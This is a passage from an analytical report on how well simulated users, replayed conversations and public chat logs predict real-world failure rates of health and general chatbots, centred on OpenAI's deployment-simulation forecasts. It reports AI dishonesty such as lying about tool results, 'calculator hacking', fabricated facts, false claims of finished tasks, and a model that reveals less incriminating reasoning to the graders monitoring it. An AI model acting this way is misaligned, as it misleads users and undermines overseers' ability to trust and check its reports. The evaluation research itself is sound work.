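| Model alone, with the full scenario | 5.1% | 43.7% |
| Simulated patient with a chatbot | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Person with a chatbot | at least 65.5% | about 57% |
| Person without one (control) | 53% | about 57% |

People with a chatbot did worse than the control group at naming a condition and no better at deciding what to do. The control group's figure for naming conditions comes from *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, heise online's news report on the study.

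For naming conditions, testing the model alone gave a failure rate too low by a factor of almost 13, and using simulated patients reduced the error to a factor of about 1.7. For choosing the course of action, both tests gave failure rates too low by a factor of about 1.3, so simulating the conversation didn't improve the estimate. Part of the gap for naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

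### What people left out and what they took from the answers

On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In the transcripts of their conversations with people, they mentioned one in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the model, or about 69% on average. The share of cases in which a model named no relevant condition is the study's closest measure of the chatbot's own failure rate. It rose from about 5% to about 31% when a person, instead of the scenario's text, supplied the facts.

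Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see why. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, and so received narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

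The second loss came after the chatbot answered. A relevant condition appeared in about 69% of conversations but in at most 34.5% of users' final answers, so no more than half of the people who saw a correct suggestion passed it on. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people wrote down, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

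GPT-4o is unlikely to make either mistake in the same way. According to its prompt, it had no medical knowledge, but an instruction doesn't remove what a model has learned. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, and a model with medical knowledge can pick out the symptoms to report. It can also recognise the best of several suggestions, or ignore the chatbot and answer from the scenario. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the course-of-action results, where the failure rate was 42.7% with a simulated patient and 43.7% with no patient.

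Simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. Because the ten were in effect one patient repeated, such a test would usually record no cases of a failure that affects one person in five.

The simulation also did little to identify the difficult scenarios. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, when simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, people did only about three points better at choosing a course of action. For naming conditions, simulated patients' results were unrelated to people's results with any of the three chatbots. Medical licensing exam questions were no better at identifying difficult scenarios. On some topics, the models answered more than 80% of exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the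 people using them got the matching scenario right.

The study tested only one simulator with one prompt, so a better simulator or prompt might come closer to the human rates. Those rates come from paid role-play, as in the τ-bench studies, so they don't reflect the fear and urgency of someone who is really ill.

### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three chatbots are now several generations old. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with current models. The failure rates in the table may be far too high for today's chatbots. The gap between people and simulated patients may not have shrunk, though, because it depends on the users as well as the model.

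*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) examined a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as whether a relative played the symptoms down. The test had no human users. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that this figure comes from only four emergencies in 16 versions each, or 64 responses. In the basic version of those four cases, the tool failed once.

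The same paper tested six newer models on the 60 basic cases. With the original wording, 81.8% of their answers were within the range the clinicians accepted. Rewriting the cases in natural language changed the direction of the errors. The models more often gave advice that was not urgent enough when details were sparse, and gave more urgent advice when cases included objective warning signs. Many of Bean and colleagues' participants typed only sparse details, so the omissions probably still matter with newer models, but how much is unknown.

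*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a Google trial with real users, which offered 5,960 adults in the United States one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the conversations as similarly safe across the three groups, and people given either of the two specialised chatbots felt prepared more often than people given the third. The trial didn't measure whether participants understood what was wrong with them or sought the right care, so it doesn't replicate the Oxford result.

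Simulated patients can still reveal faults in current systems when testers script the difficult behaviour. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three health chatbots that organisations in India, Kenya and South Africa run on WhatsApp. They told their simulated users to play symptoms down, because such users are too cooperative by default, as Zhou and colleagues found with customers. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but then withdrew their advice, although the user had reported nothing new. When a simulated user who was 32 weeks pregnant suggested that her baby was moving less because babies sleep a lot, one chatbot agreed that this could be normal. Local staff compared the simulated users with samples of earlier real conversations, which makes the failure believable. But Mittal and colleagues chose how often users would argue, so the tests can't show how often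 the chatbots fail with real users.

### Comparing the language of real and generated patients

Few developers can run a trial with 1,298 people, and such a trial would be hard to justify for conversations about suicide. An alternative is to check whether simulated patients at least sound like real ones. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for a benchmark of mental health conversations with 200 simulated patients, 160 of whom are at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or some combination of these. GPT-4o plays every patient for up to 20 turns, and a second copy of GPT-4o grades the chatbot.

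For the comparison, Vowels and colleagues used 50 conversations between real people and Amanda, a mental health chatbot. They cut the users' words into 1,658 pieces of about 20 words each and did the same with the generated patients' words. A language model then turned every piece into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Three measures compared the two collections:

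- **Nearest-neighbour cosine distance** is the typical distance from a piece in one collection to the closest piece in the other. It ranged from 0.404 to 0.486 across four models that played the patient.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy** compares how similar pieces are within each collection with how similar they are across the two. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.024.
- **Fréchet distance** compares the centre and spread of the two collections. It ranged from 0.056 to 0.076.

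Lower values mean greater similarity, and Vowels and colleagues conclude that the synthetic patients are a realistic basis for comparing chatbots. They don't give a reference point, such as the distance between two sets of real conversations, so the numbers are hard to interpret. The real users also spoke aloud, and none were at risk, because the original studies had excluded anyone who was. The comparison therefore used only generated patients without risk, and it provides no direct evidence about the 160 at-risk patients for whom the benchmark was created.

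Even a perfect score on these measures would not establish the failure rate. Suppose two people use exactly the same sentences, including one about having saved up pills. One says it unprompted in the second turn, and the other only after the chatbot has asked about safety. The distance between them is zero when their words are cut into pieces and compared, but a chatbot that never asks about safety will learn about the pills only from the first person. In K-Bench, good chatbots differ from bad ones mainly in asking such questions. Scores for exploring risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1 out of 100, while most other scores were close to the maximum. Vowels and colleagues wrote disclosure rules that partly determine when a simulated patient reveals a risk, and comparing embeddings doesn't test those rules.

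The sum over contexts from the first section shows how close a match would have to be. Let p(c) be how common a context is in real use and s(c) how common it is in the test. If the chatbot and the grader are the same in both, then

|real failure rate − test failure rate| ≤ ½ × Σ |p(c) − s(c)|

The right-hand side is the share of contexts that would have to change to turn one mix into the other. If that share is 1%, the failure rates can differ by one percentage point, which is far too large an error when estimating how often a rare failure occurs. A comparison of 20-word pieces can't measure the share, because a context includes the whole conversation so far.

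*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) makes a related criticism of asking people or models to judge generated conversations one at a time, because each may look realistic while the collection lacks the variety of real users. The paper compares simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations across 16 kinds of chatbot use, and warns that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are.

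### Simulated patients with every symptom

*The Average Patient* (2026) measures how this lack of variety affects a test. The researchers had 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and compared their answers with those of real respondents who had the same total score. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, measures how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression. Real people with a high total usually have some symptoms badly and may not have others at all, whereas the models reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. At matched high totals, 99% to 100% of the models' responses included all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with 47% to 62% of people's. Across the questionnaires, real respondents differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients did.

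People who pretend to be ill answer more like real patients than models do. In one dataset, experimenters offered uninjured students money to fake an injury. These students answered "not at all" to questions about symptoms of trauma 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. For models playing an injured student, the ratio was at most 0.37.

The researchers then had an AI agent interview simulated patients and estimate the severity of their depression. When the patient's prompt stated only a severity, such as "moderate", the agent's estimate matched it in 20% to 26% of interviews. When the prompt contained a real person's answers to the questionnaire, the estimate matched in 42% to 61%. Because the agent was the same in both cases, much of its apparent failure rate came from simulated patients who described themselves as more ill than their label.

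Simulated patients given only a severity label had every symptom, so they could also hide a fault in the agent. An agent that reported every symptom as present, whatever the patient said, would look almost perfect with them. With patients based on real answers, it would be right on 81% of symptoms, compared with 96% to 98% for the agent in the study. Basing patients on real answers restored half to two thirds of the missing variety, and telling the models that people differ helped much less.

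### OpenAI's hard tests and live traffic

OpenAI can compare tests with real use on a larger scale than academic researchers can. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations per topic. It also estimates how much failures decreased in live traffic. A failure is a response that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for the topic. The table converts the test scores into failure rates.

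| Topic | Test failures, August and October | Reduction in the test | Estimated reduction in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% and 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly predicted the direction of change for all three topics. For psychosis and emotional reliance, they overestimated the improvement, and the share of failures that remained was more than three times as large in live traffic as in the tests.

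The close match on self-harm is limited evidence because the two columns don't measure quite the same change. The live figure reflects additional safeguards as well as the new model. The match also depends on which test is used. In two other self-harm tests reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), failures fell by 47% for users who express intent and 44% for requests for instructions, compared with 65% in live traffic.

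OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, which probably explains part of the gap. The developers set out to fix those same weaknesses, and the update may have helped less with the other failures that occur in ordinary conversations.

The grader's false alarms could produce a similar gap, since they shrink any measured change. If the true failure rate in live conversations on a topic fell from 5% to 0.5%, that would be a 90% reduction. But if the grader caught every failure and also wrongly flagged 1.5% of good responses, the measured rate would fall from 6.4% to 2.0%, a reduction of only 69%. The same false alarm rate would hardly affect the August test score, because most of the responses there really were failures. OpenAI doesn't publish the grader's error rates for live traffic, so outsiders can't tell how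 much of the gap is real.

OpenAI publishes only the reductions in live failure rates, not the rates themselves. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The test scores can't be used to work out the live rates, since OpenAI states that the error rates on its tests don't represent average traffic. The scores support comparisons between versions of a model on hard cases, while the live estimates are better evidence of whether users are better off. OpenAI later began using replayed conversations to try to forecast live failure rates before release.

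OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But in K-Bench, 89 of the 200 patients are in imminent danger, so its average scores are a poor estimate of how often a chatbot fails across all its users.

Even with the right conversations, the failure rate depends on who judges the responses. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses, and they agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. These reductions aren't comparable with those in the table, which use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline.

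## OpenAI's forecasts from replayed user conversations

OpenAI can test a new model on a very large stock of recent conversations with real users, which most developers lack. Its method, deployment simulation, takes a conversation someone had with the current version of ChatGPT, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the unreleased model write the next response. A grader then labels that response. Real users wrote the messages and determined the mix of requests, so only the response is new. The method therefore shows how accurate a forecast can be when testers don't have to invent users or guess what they will ask for.

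### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose people are still using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe five steps for making this forecast.

1. They pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one they keep the prefix, which is everything up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment meant to resemble live ChatGPT.
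3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. They add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and count the failures. The share of responses that fail is the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on live GPT-5.4 conversations. They check whether the list was complete, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each forecast came.

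Freezing the graders matters because it stops anyone from adjusting the definition of a failure once the outcome is known.

In terms of the sum over contexts from the first section, the replay combines the old model's contexts with the new model's failure probabilities:

forecast = Σ p_old(c) × q_new(c)

The live rate after the release is Σ p_new(c) × q_new(c). The change in the live rate from one model to the next therefore has two parts:

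change = Σ p_old(c) × [q_new(c) − q_old(c)] + Σ [p_new(c) − p_old(c)] × q_new(c)

The first part is the effect of swapping the model while the contexts stay the same, and a replay can measure it. The second is the effect of a change in the contexts, which may happen because users start asking for different things or because the new model's earlier responses change the course of conversations. Replaying old prefixes doesn't measure this second part.

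### The data and the measure of error

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all from the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. They could make forecasts for three of the four releases, because GPT-5 has no predecessor in the data. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

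Eleven of the 20 failure categories OpenAI tracked concern what the model writes, such as hateful or sexual content, or responses that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded all 20 categories.

These failures are rare, with rates from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 responses in live GPT-5.4 traffic. If error were measured in percentage points, almost any forecast would look accurate. For example, a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 and an outcome of 35.2 differ by only 0.03 points. Williams and colleagues therefore use the multiplicative error, the larger rate divided by the smaller, which is 21× in this example. To avoid dividing by zero when a sample contains no failures, they calculate each rate as (failures + ½) ÷ (responses + 1).

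The three forecasts, each covering 20 categories, give 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5×.

The correlation is weak evidence that simulation improves the forecasts, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and the common ones tend to stay common from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and outcome, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's live rates as the forecast, without any simulation, gives about 0.87.

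### Predicting whether failures will rise or fall

Before it had this method, OpenAI relied on tests called Challenging Prompts, whose results it reports in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. These prompts also come from real users, but OpenAI selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave. Comparing the two methods therefore nearly isolates the benefit of using a representative sample.

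The hard prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, all of them disallowed content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In each case, Williams and colleagues predicted a rise or a fall twice, once by comparing the old and new models' failure rates on the hard prompts and once by comparing their simulated rates. The table shows how often each method got the direction right.

| Cases | Replayed conversations | Hard prompts |
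|---|---|---|
| Live rate changed by at least 1.5× | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Live rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All changes, GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The top row is the study's best-known result, and it is good evidence that replaying works better than testing on hard prompts when a failure rate changes a lot. However, only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the release with blinded forecasts. Three of the 13, one from each release, concern extremism. No model failed any of the hard prompts in that category, so the hard-prompt method predicted no change, which counts as a miss. Without extremism, replaying was right in 9 of 10 cases and hard prompts in 7 of 10. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

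The 1.5× threshold applies to the actual change, which nobody knows until after the release, so a company deciding whether to release a model has only the predicted change to go on. By the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5× in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of those 12. A large predicted change in these categories was therefore usually informative before the release.

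### Why selected hard prompts mislead about rates

Hard prompts give much worse estimates of how often a failure occurs. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 16.9% of the hard prompts about graphic violence, 21.0% about harassment and 6.7% about sexual content. In live traffic, the rates were 13.7, 63.4 and 110.2 per 100,000. The rate on hard prompts was therefore about 1,200 times the live rate for violence, 330 times for harassment and 60 times for sexual content. The ranking also changed, with sexual content the least common of the three failures on hard prompts but the most common in live traffic.

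No single conversion factor can repair this, so Williams and colleagues fitted a separate relation for each category:

log(live rate) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

They estimated α and β from only three earlier models, so the fit is fragile. For advice on non-violent crimes, GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts, and the formula gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, 16 times as high. The simulation's forecast was 12.0.

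Selecting hard prompts can also reverse the apparent direction of a change in the failure rate. Suppose the prompts in a hard test represent 0.1% of traffic. The old model fails on 20% of them and on 0.02% of everything else, so its overall rate is about 0.04%. Developers then fix most of the known problems but introduce a new one elsewhere. The new model fails on 5% of the hard prompts and on 0.05% of everything else, so its overall rate is about 0.055%. The failure rate on the test falls by three quarters, but the overall rate rises by more than a third. The opposite happened with GPT-5.1, whose failure rate on hard prompts about violent crimes rose from 1.8% to 4.1% while the live rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

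Grader errors can also make the results misleading, because a small test may contain many examples of whatever the grader gets wrong. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's poor score on one hard test to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still includes these tests alongside a deployment simulation.

### Three forecasts for GPT-5.4

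The GPT-5.4 forecasts ranged from nearly exact to badly wrong, as three categories show. Rates are per 100,000 responses. The last column gives the error of a simple baseline forecast, that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2.

| Category | GPT-5.2 live | Forecast | GPT-5.4 live | Error of forecast | Error if no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
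| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

"Lying about tools" means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. The simulation predicted that this would become three times as common, and it did. Only a test that ran the new model could have shown this increase in advance.

The simulation predicted a 40% increase in hateful responses, but the actual rate more than doubled. A company relying on this forecast would have correctly expected an increase but underestimated its size.

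In calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic and then acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. The error is too large to be due to chance. If the forecast came from about 200,000 prefixes, it was based on roughly three flagged responses, whereas the rate later seen in deployment would have produced about 70.

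The same behaviour provides the best evidence for the audit in step 3. Williams and colleagues audited a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. This was a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour, so it is limited evidence that an audit would catch the next new problem. But it shows that a replay can reveal a failure and still give a very inaccurate estimate of its frequency.

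### No overall gain over the previous model's rate

Williams and colleagues publicly preregistered their main hypothesis, which was that simulation would forecast the GPT-5.4 rates better than assuming the rates would not change. The results did not support this hypothesis.

They scored each forecast f by how surprising it made the live count, where K is the number of failures in N live responses:

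score = −[K × log(f) + (N − K) × log(1 − f)] ÷ N

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time.

The average depends heavily on single categories. Because the score gives more weight to common failures, the error that worsened the simulation's average most was on fabricated facts, not calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall from 267.7 to 127.2, but it rose to 322.3. Without this category, the simulation's average would have been better than that of the previous rate. But lying about tools helped the simulation's average about as much as fabricated facts hurt it, and without that category the average would have been much worse.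 Without calculator hacking, the simulation would still have been marginally worse than the previous rate.

The multiplicative errors lead to much the same conclusion. The median error, calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, is about 1.5× both for the simulation and for using the previous rate as the forecast. The simulation was off by more than 2× in five categories and the previous rate in seven, but the simulation's worst error was 21×, compared with about 5× for the previous rate.

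Simulation had a smaller error than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose live rate changed by at least 1.5×, which are the ones that matter most. It did so in only three of the other nine, because a biased estimate can hardly beat the old rate when little has changed. Again, the categories can be split this way only once the live rates are known.

A developer can instead look only at categories where the forecast differed from the previous live rate by at least 1.5×. GPT-5.4 had eight, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in five. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation predicted a large fall and the rate rose. It predicted only one large rise, in lying about tools, and that rate did rise. Eight categories are too few to establish a pattern, but a company would be unwise to relax a safeguard because a simulation of this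 kind predicted an improvement.

Reports of the research have given these results less attention. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the success rates of 92% and 54% (12 and 7 of 13) for predicting the direction of change, but does not mention that the simulation did not predict better than the previous rate. OpenAI's summary compares the simulation with the previous rate only for categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×.

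### Forecasts revised after the release

OpenAI registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance to rule out hindsight, but the researchers later changed both the forecasts and some of the figures they compared the forecasts with. They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

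They then found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. An error in their code had worsened the estimates from hard prompts, and they had miscopied the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows the number of categories in which the simulation scored better at each stage, with the p-value for the average score. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the two methods were equally good.

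| Version | Against the previous rate | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before the release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, outcomes not yet seen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

In practice, forecasts would have to be made before the release. The April forecasts were not, although they were made without knowledge of the outcomes. Only the March forecasts were made before the release, and they did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

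The p-value for the final result against hard prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the result as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Nearly all of the simulation's advantage in this comparison comes from three categories: sexual content, non-violent crimes and extremism. In the last two, GPT-5.4 had failed none of the hard prompts, so the formula had little evidence on which to base a forecast.

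The researchers published every version, and both corrections counted against their own method, so none of this suggests that they were hiding anything. There is moderate evidence that simulation forecasts rates better than hard prompts do, but no good evidence so far that it forecasts them better overall than last month's live rate does.

### Environment error and prefix error

When a forecast is wrong, either the replay did not resemble live ChatGPT closely enough, or the old prefixes did not resemble the new ones. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to prefixes from its own live conversations, which they could do only after its release.

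This replay and the live traffic share the same model and the same prefixes. Apart from chance, any difference between their failure rates must come from the environment, for example from different system instructions or tools that behave differently. Williams and colleagues call this environment error. The extra replay also shares its model and environment with the original forecast, so any difference between those two must come from the prefixes. This is prefix error. The two combine by multiplication:

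live rate ÷ forecast = (live rate ÷ rate on own prefixes) × (rate on own prefixes ÷ forecast)

The prefix and environment errors can also partly cancel. Suppose the forecast is 30 per 100,000, the replay on the model's own prefixes gives 20, and the live rate is 40. The prefix error makes the forecast 1.5× too high and the environment error makes it 2× too low, so overall it is only 1.33× too low. Removing only the environment error would make the forecast worse, leaving it 1.5× too high.

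For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, although one would expect outdated prefixes to be the greater problem because users adapt to each new model. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The total error for calculator hacking was 21×, so the environment accounted for a factor of at least eight. That is plausible because calculator hacking is the misuse of a tool, and how often it happens depends on how the tool is offered and how it responds. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate the responses differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

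OpenAI considers this good news because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the finding comes from one transition between two similar models. Williams and colleagues caution that it does not show how well the method would work for a model that can do something quite new.

Prefix error probably also depends on timing. Failure rates varied from week to week under the same model, and for the typical category they varied more between weeks than between releases. Some of this may reflect changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions. Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations would have been better. The GPT-5.4 outcomes come from two weeks in March 2026 and, given this variation, a forecast that was right for those weeks could have been wrong for May.

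### Comparing one simulation with another

If the environment distorts the old model's rate and the new model's rate in the same way, comparing simulations of the two models removes much of the distortion. OpenAI took this approach in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), replaying GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reporting the difference.

The published figures for GPT-5.4 allow a rough test of the idea. A corrected forecast multiplies the previous live rate by the simulated change:

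corrected forecast = previous live rate × (new model's simulated rate ÷ old model's simulated rate)

For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both well below the live rates. The correction raises the GPT-5.4 forecast from 36.5 to 54.4 and reduces its error from 1.7× to 1.2×. For hate, the error falls from 1.6× to 1.25×. Across the nine categories with the necessary figures, the median error falls from about 1.5× to about 1.25×, but the correction makes some forecasts worse, including those for sexual content and non-violent crimes. This check was done after the fact on only nine categories, which don't include calculator hacking, so it can't establish whether the correction would work in general.

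The replay environment seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own prefixes, the median environment error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour such as dishonesty. Most of the differences for disallowed content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large for that.

OpenAI forecast that with GPT-5.6 Sol, sexual content violations would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%. It also expected about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task and a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty. It treated a change as real if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, without adjusting for the number of categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, about two would still pass that test, so some of these four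 predicted changes may be noise.

OpenAI did not check its GPT-5.5 forecasts in that document because it had changed the simulation so much that the new live measurements were not comparable with the old predictions. It promised to make such checks possible in future. Improvements to the simulation are welcome, but each change of this kind delays evidence of whether the forecasts have become more accurate.

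### Conversations that the forecasts leave out

The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the coding agent Codex, and all products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. People may well prefer temporary chats for embarrassing or illicit requests, so the failure rate there could be quite different. The researchers left out the same traffic when they measured the outcomes, so a close match between forecasts and outcomes doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate for the excluded traffic.

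Most of the agents in this report fall outside these limits. An airline's customer-service agent would normally run through OpenAI's interface for developers, and its failures depend on databases and tools that a replay has to simulate. OpenAI has since extended the method to its employees' coding tasks, with another model simulating the tools. Williams and colleagues also tried replaying public chatbot logs, which outsiders can use without access to private conversations, but the errors were larger.

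The replay also stops after one response, so the user never reacts to the new model, and the earlier responses in the prefix are the old model's. Suppose a user spends five messages trying to talk the model into something, and the old model refuses each time. The new model sees four refusals before it answers the fifth message, and may continue the pattern. In live use, it might have given in at the second message. Prefix error, which includes this effect, was moderate for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. Simulating more turns would also reintroduce a simulated user, with the problems that τ-bench revealed.

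### Dependence on OpenAI's graders

The simulation forecasts how often a grader will flag a response, which may differ from how often the model fails. OpenAI uses the same graders before and after the release, so their mistakes affect both the forecast and the rate it is checked against, which can make the forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 20 of every 100,000 good responses, and the new model fails 10 times per 100,000 responses in live use but only twice per 100,000 in the simulation. The grader would flag about 22 responses per 100,000 in the simulation and 30 in live use, so the forecast would appear to be off by a factor of 1.4 when it is actually off by a factor of 5.

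Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but they do not report the false-positive rates needed to correct for grader error. In the GPT-5.6 document, OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours and that the grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise than others. Fabricated facts was the most common failure in the GPT-5.4 study and contributed the largest loss in the comparison with the previous rate. Grader error could therefore explain part of that loss, as well as part of the close agreement in other categories.

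For dishonesty, the graders also read the model's reasoning. They count a statement as a fabricated fact, for example, if the model presents it as true but its reasoning indicates otherwise. If a later model made the same false statements without revealing its doubts in its reasoning, the measured rate would fall in both the simulation and live traffic, and the forecast would appear correct. This is a practical concern because OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

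## Public chat logs and fully generated audits as substitutes for private data

Outside evaluators, such as academics and government institutes, can't replay recent ChatGPT conversations, because OpenAI keeps them private. They can replay older conversations that people agreed to make public, or have a model generate the whole test. OpenAI has checked failure rates estimated from public conversations against its own rates in deployment. Nobody appears to have published such a check for fully generated tests, though one comparison found that public conversations and generated tests rank models in almost the same order.

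### Who contributed to WildChat

OpenAI used *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the same public collection of chats that supplied RealUserSim's user profiles. The researchers built it by putting two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Users didn't need an account but had to agree that their conversations could be published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about 1.04 million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. About 22% of the addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China.

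People who find such a site and agree to publish their chats are not a random sample of chatbot users. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9% began with a request for creative writing or other writing help, and 6.7% with a request about code. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of users' messages, nearly nine in ten of them for sexual content. Many users pasted in jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Only 211 users sent one jailbreak a total of 3,903 times, so the measured rate of a rare failure can depend on the habits of a few hundred people.

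In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later, larger version of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used either service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. Programming made up 14.5% in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

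A difference like this can change a failure rate considerably. If a model produces disallowed sexual content in 200 of every 100,000 creative-writing responses and 20 of every 100,000 others, its overall rate would be about 59 per 100,000 with WildChat's share of creative writing and 26 with Copilot's. This difference alone would make the estimate 2.2× too high. Evaluators could correct part of the error by weighting topics to match current use, but weighting can't add kinds of conversation that WildChat lacks.

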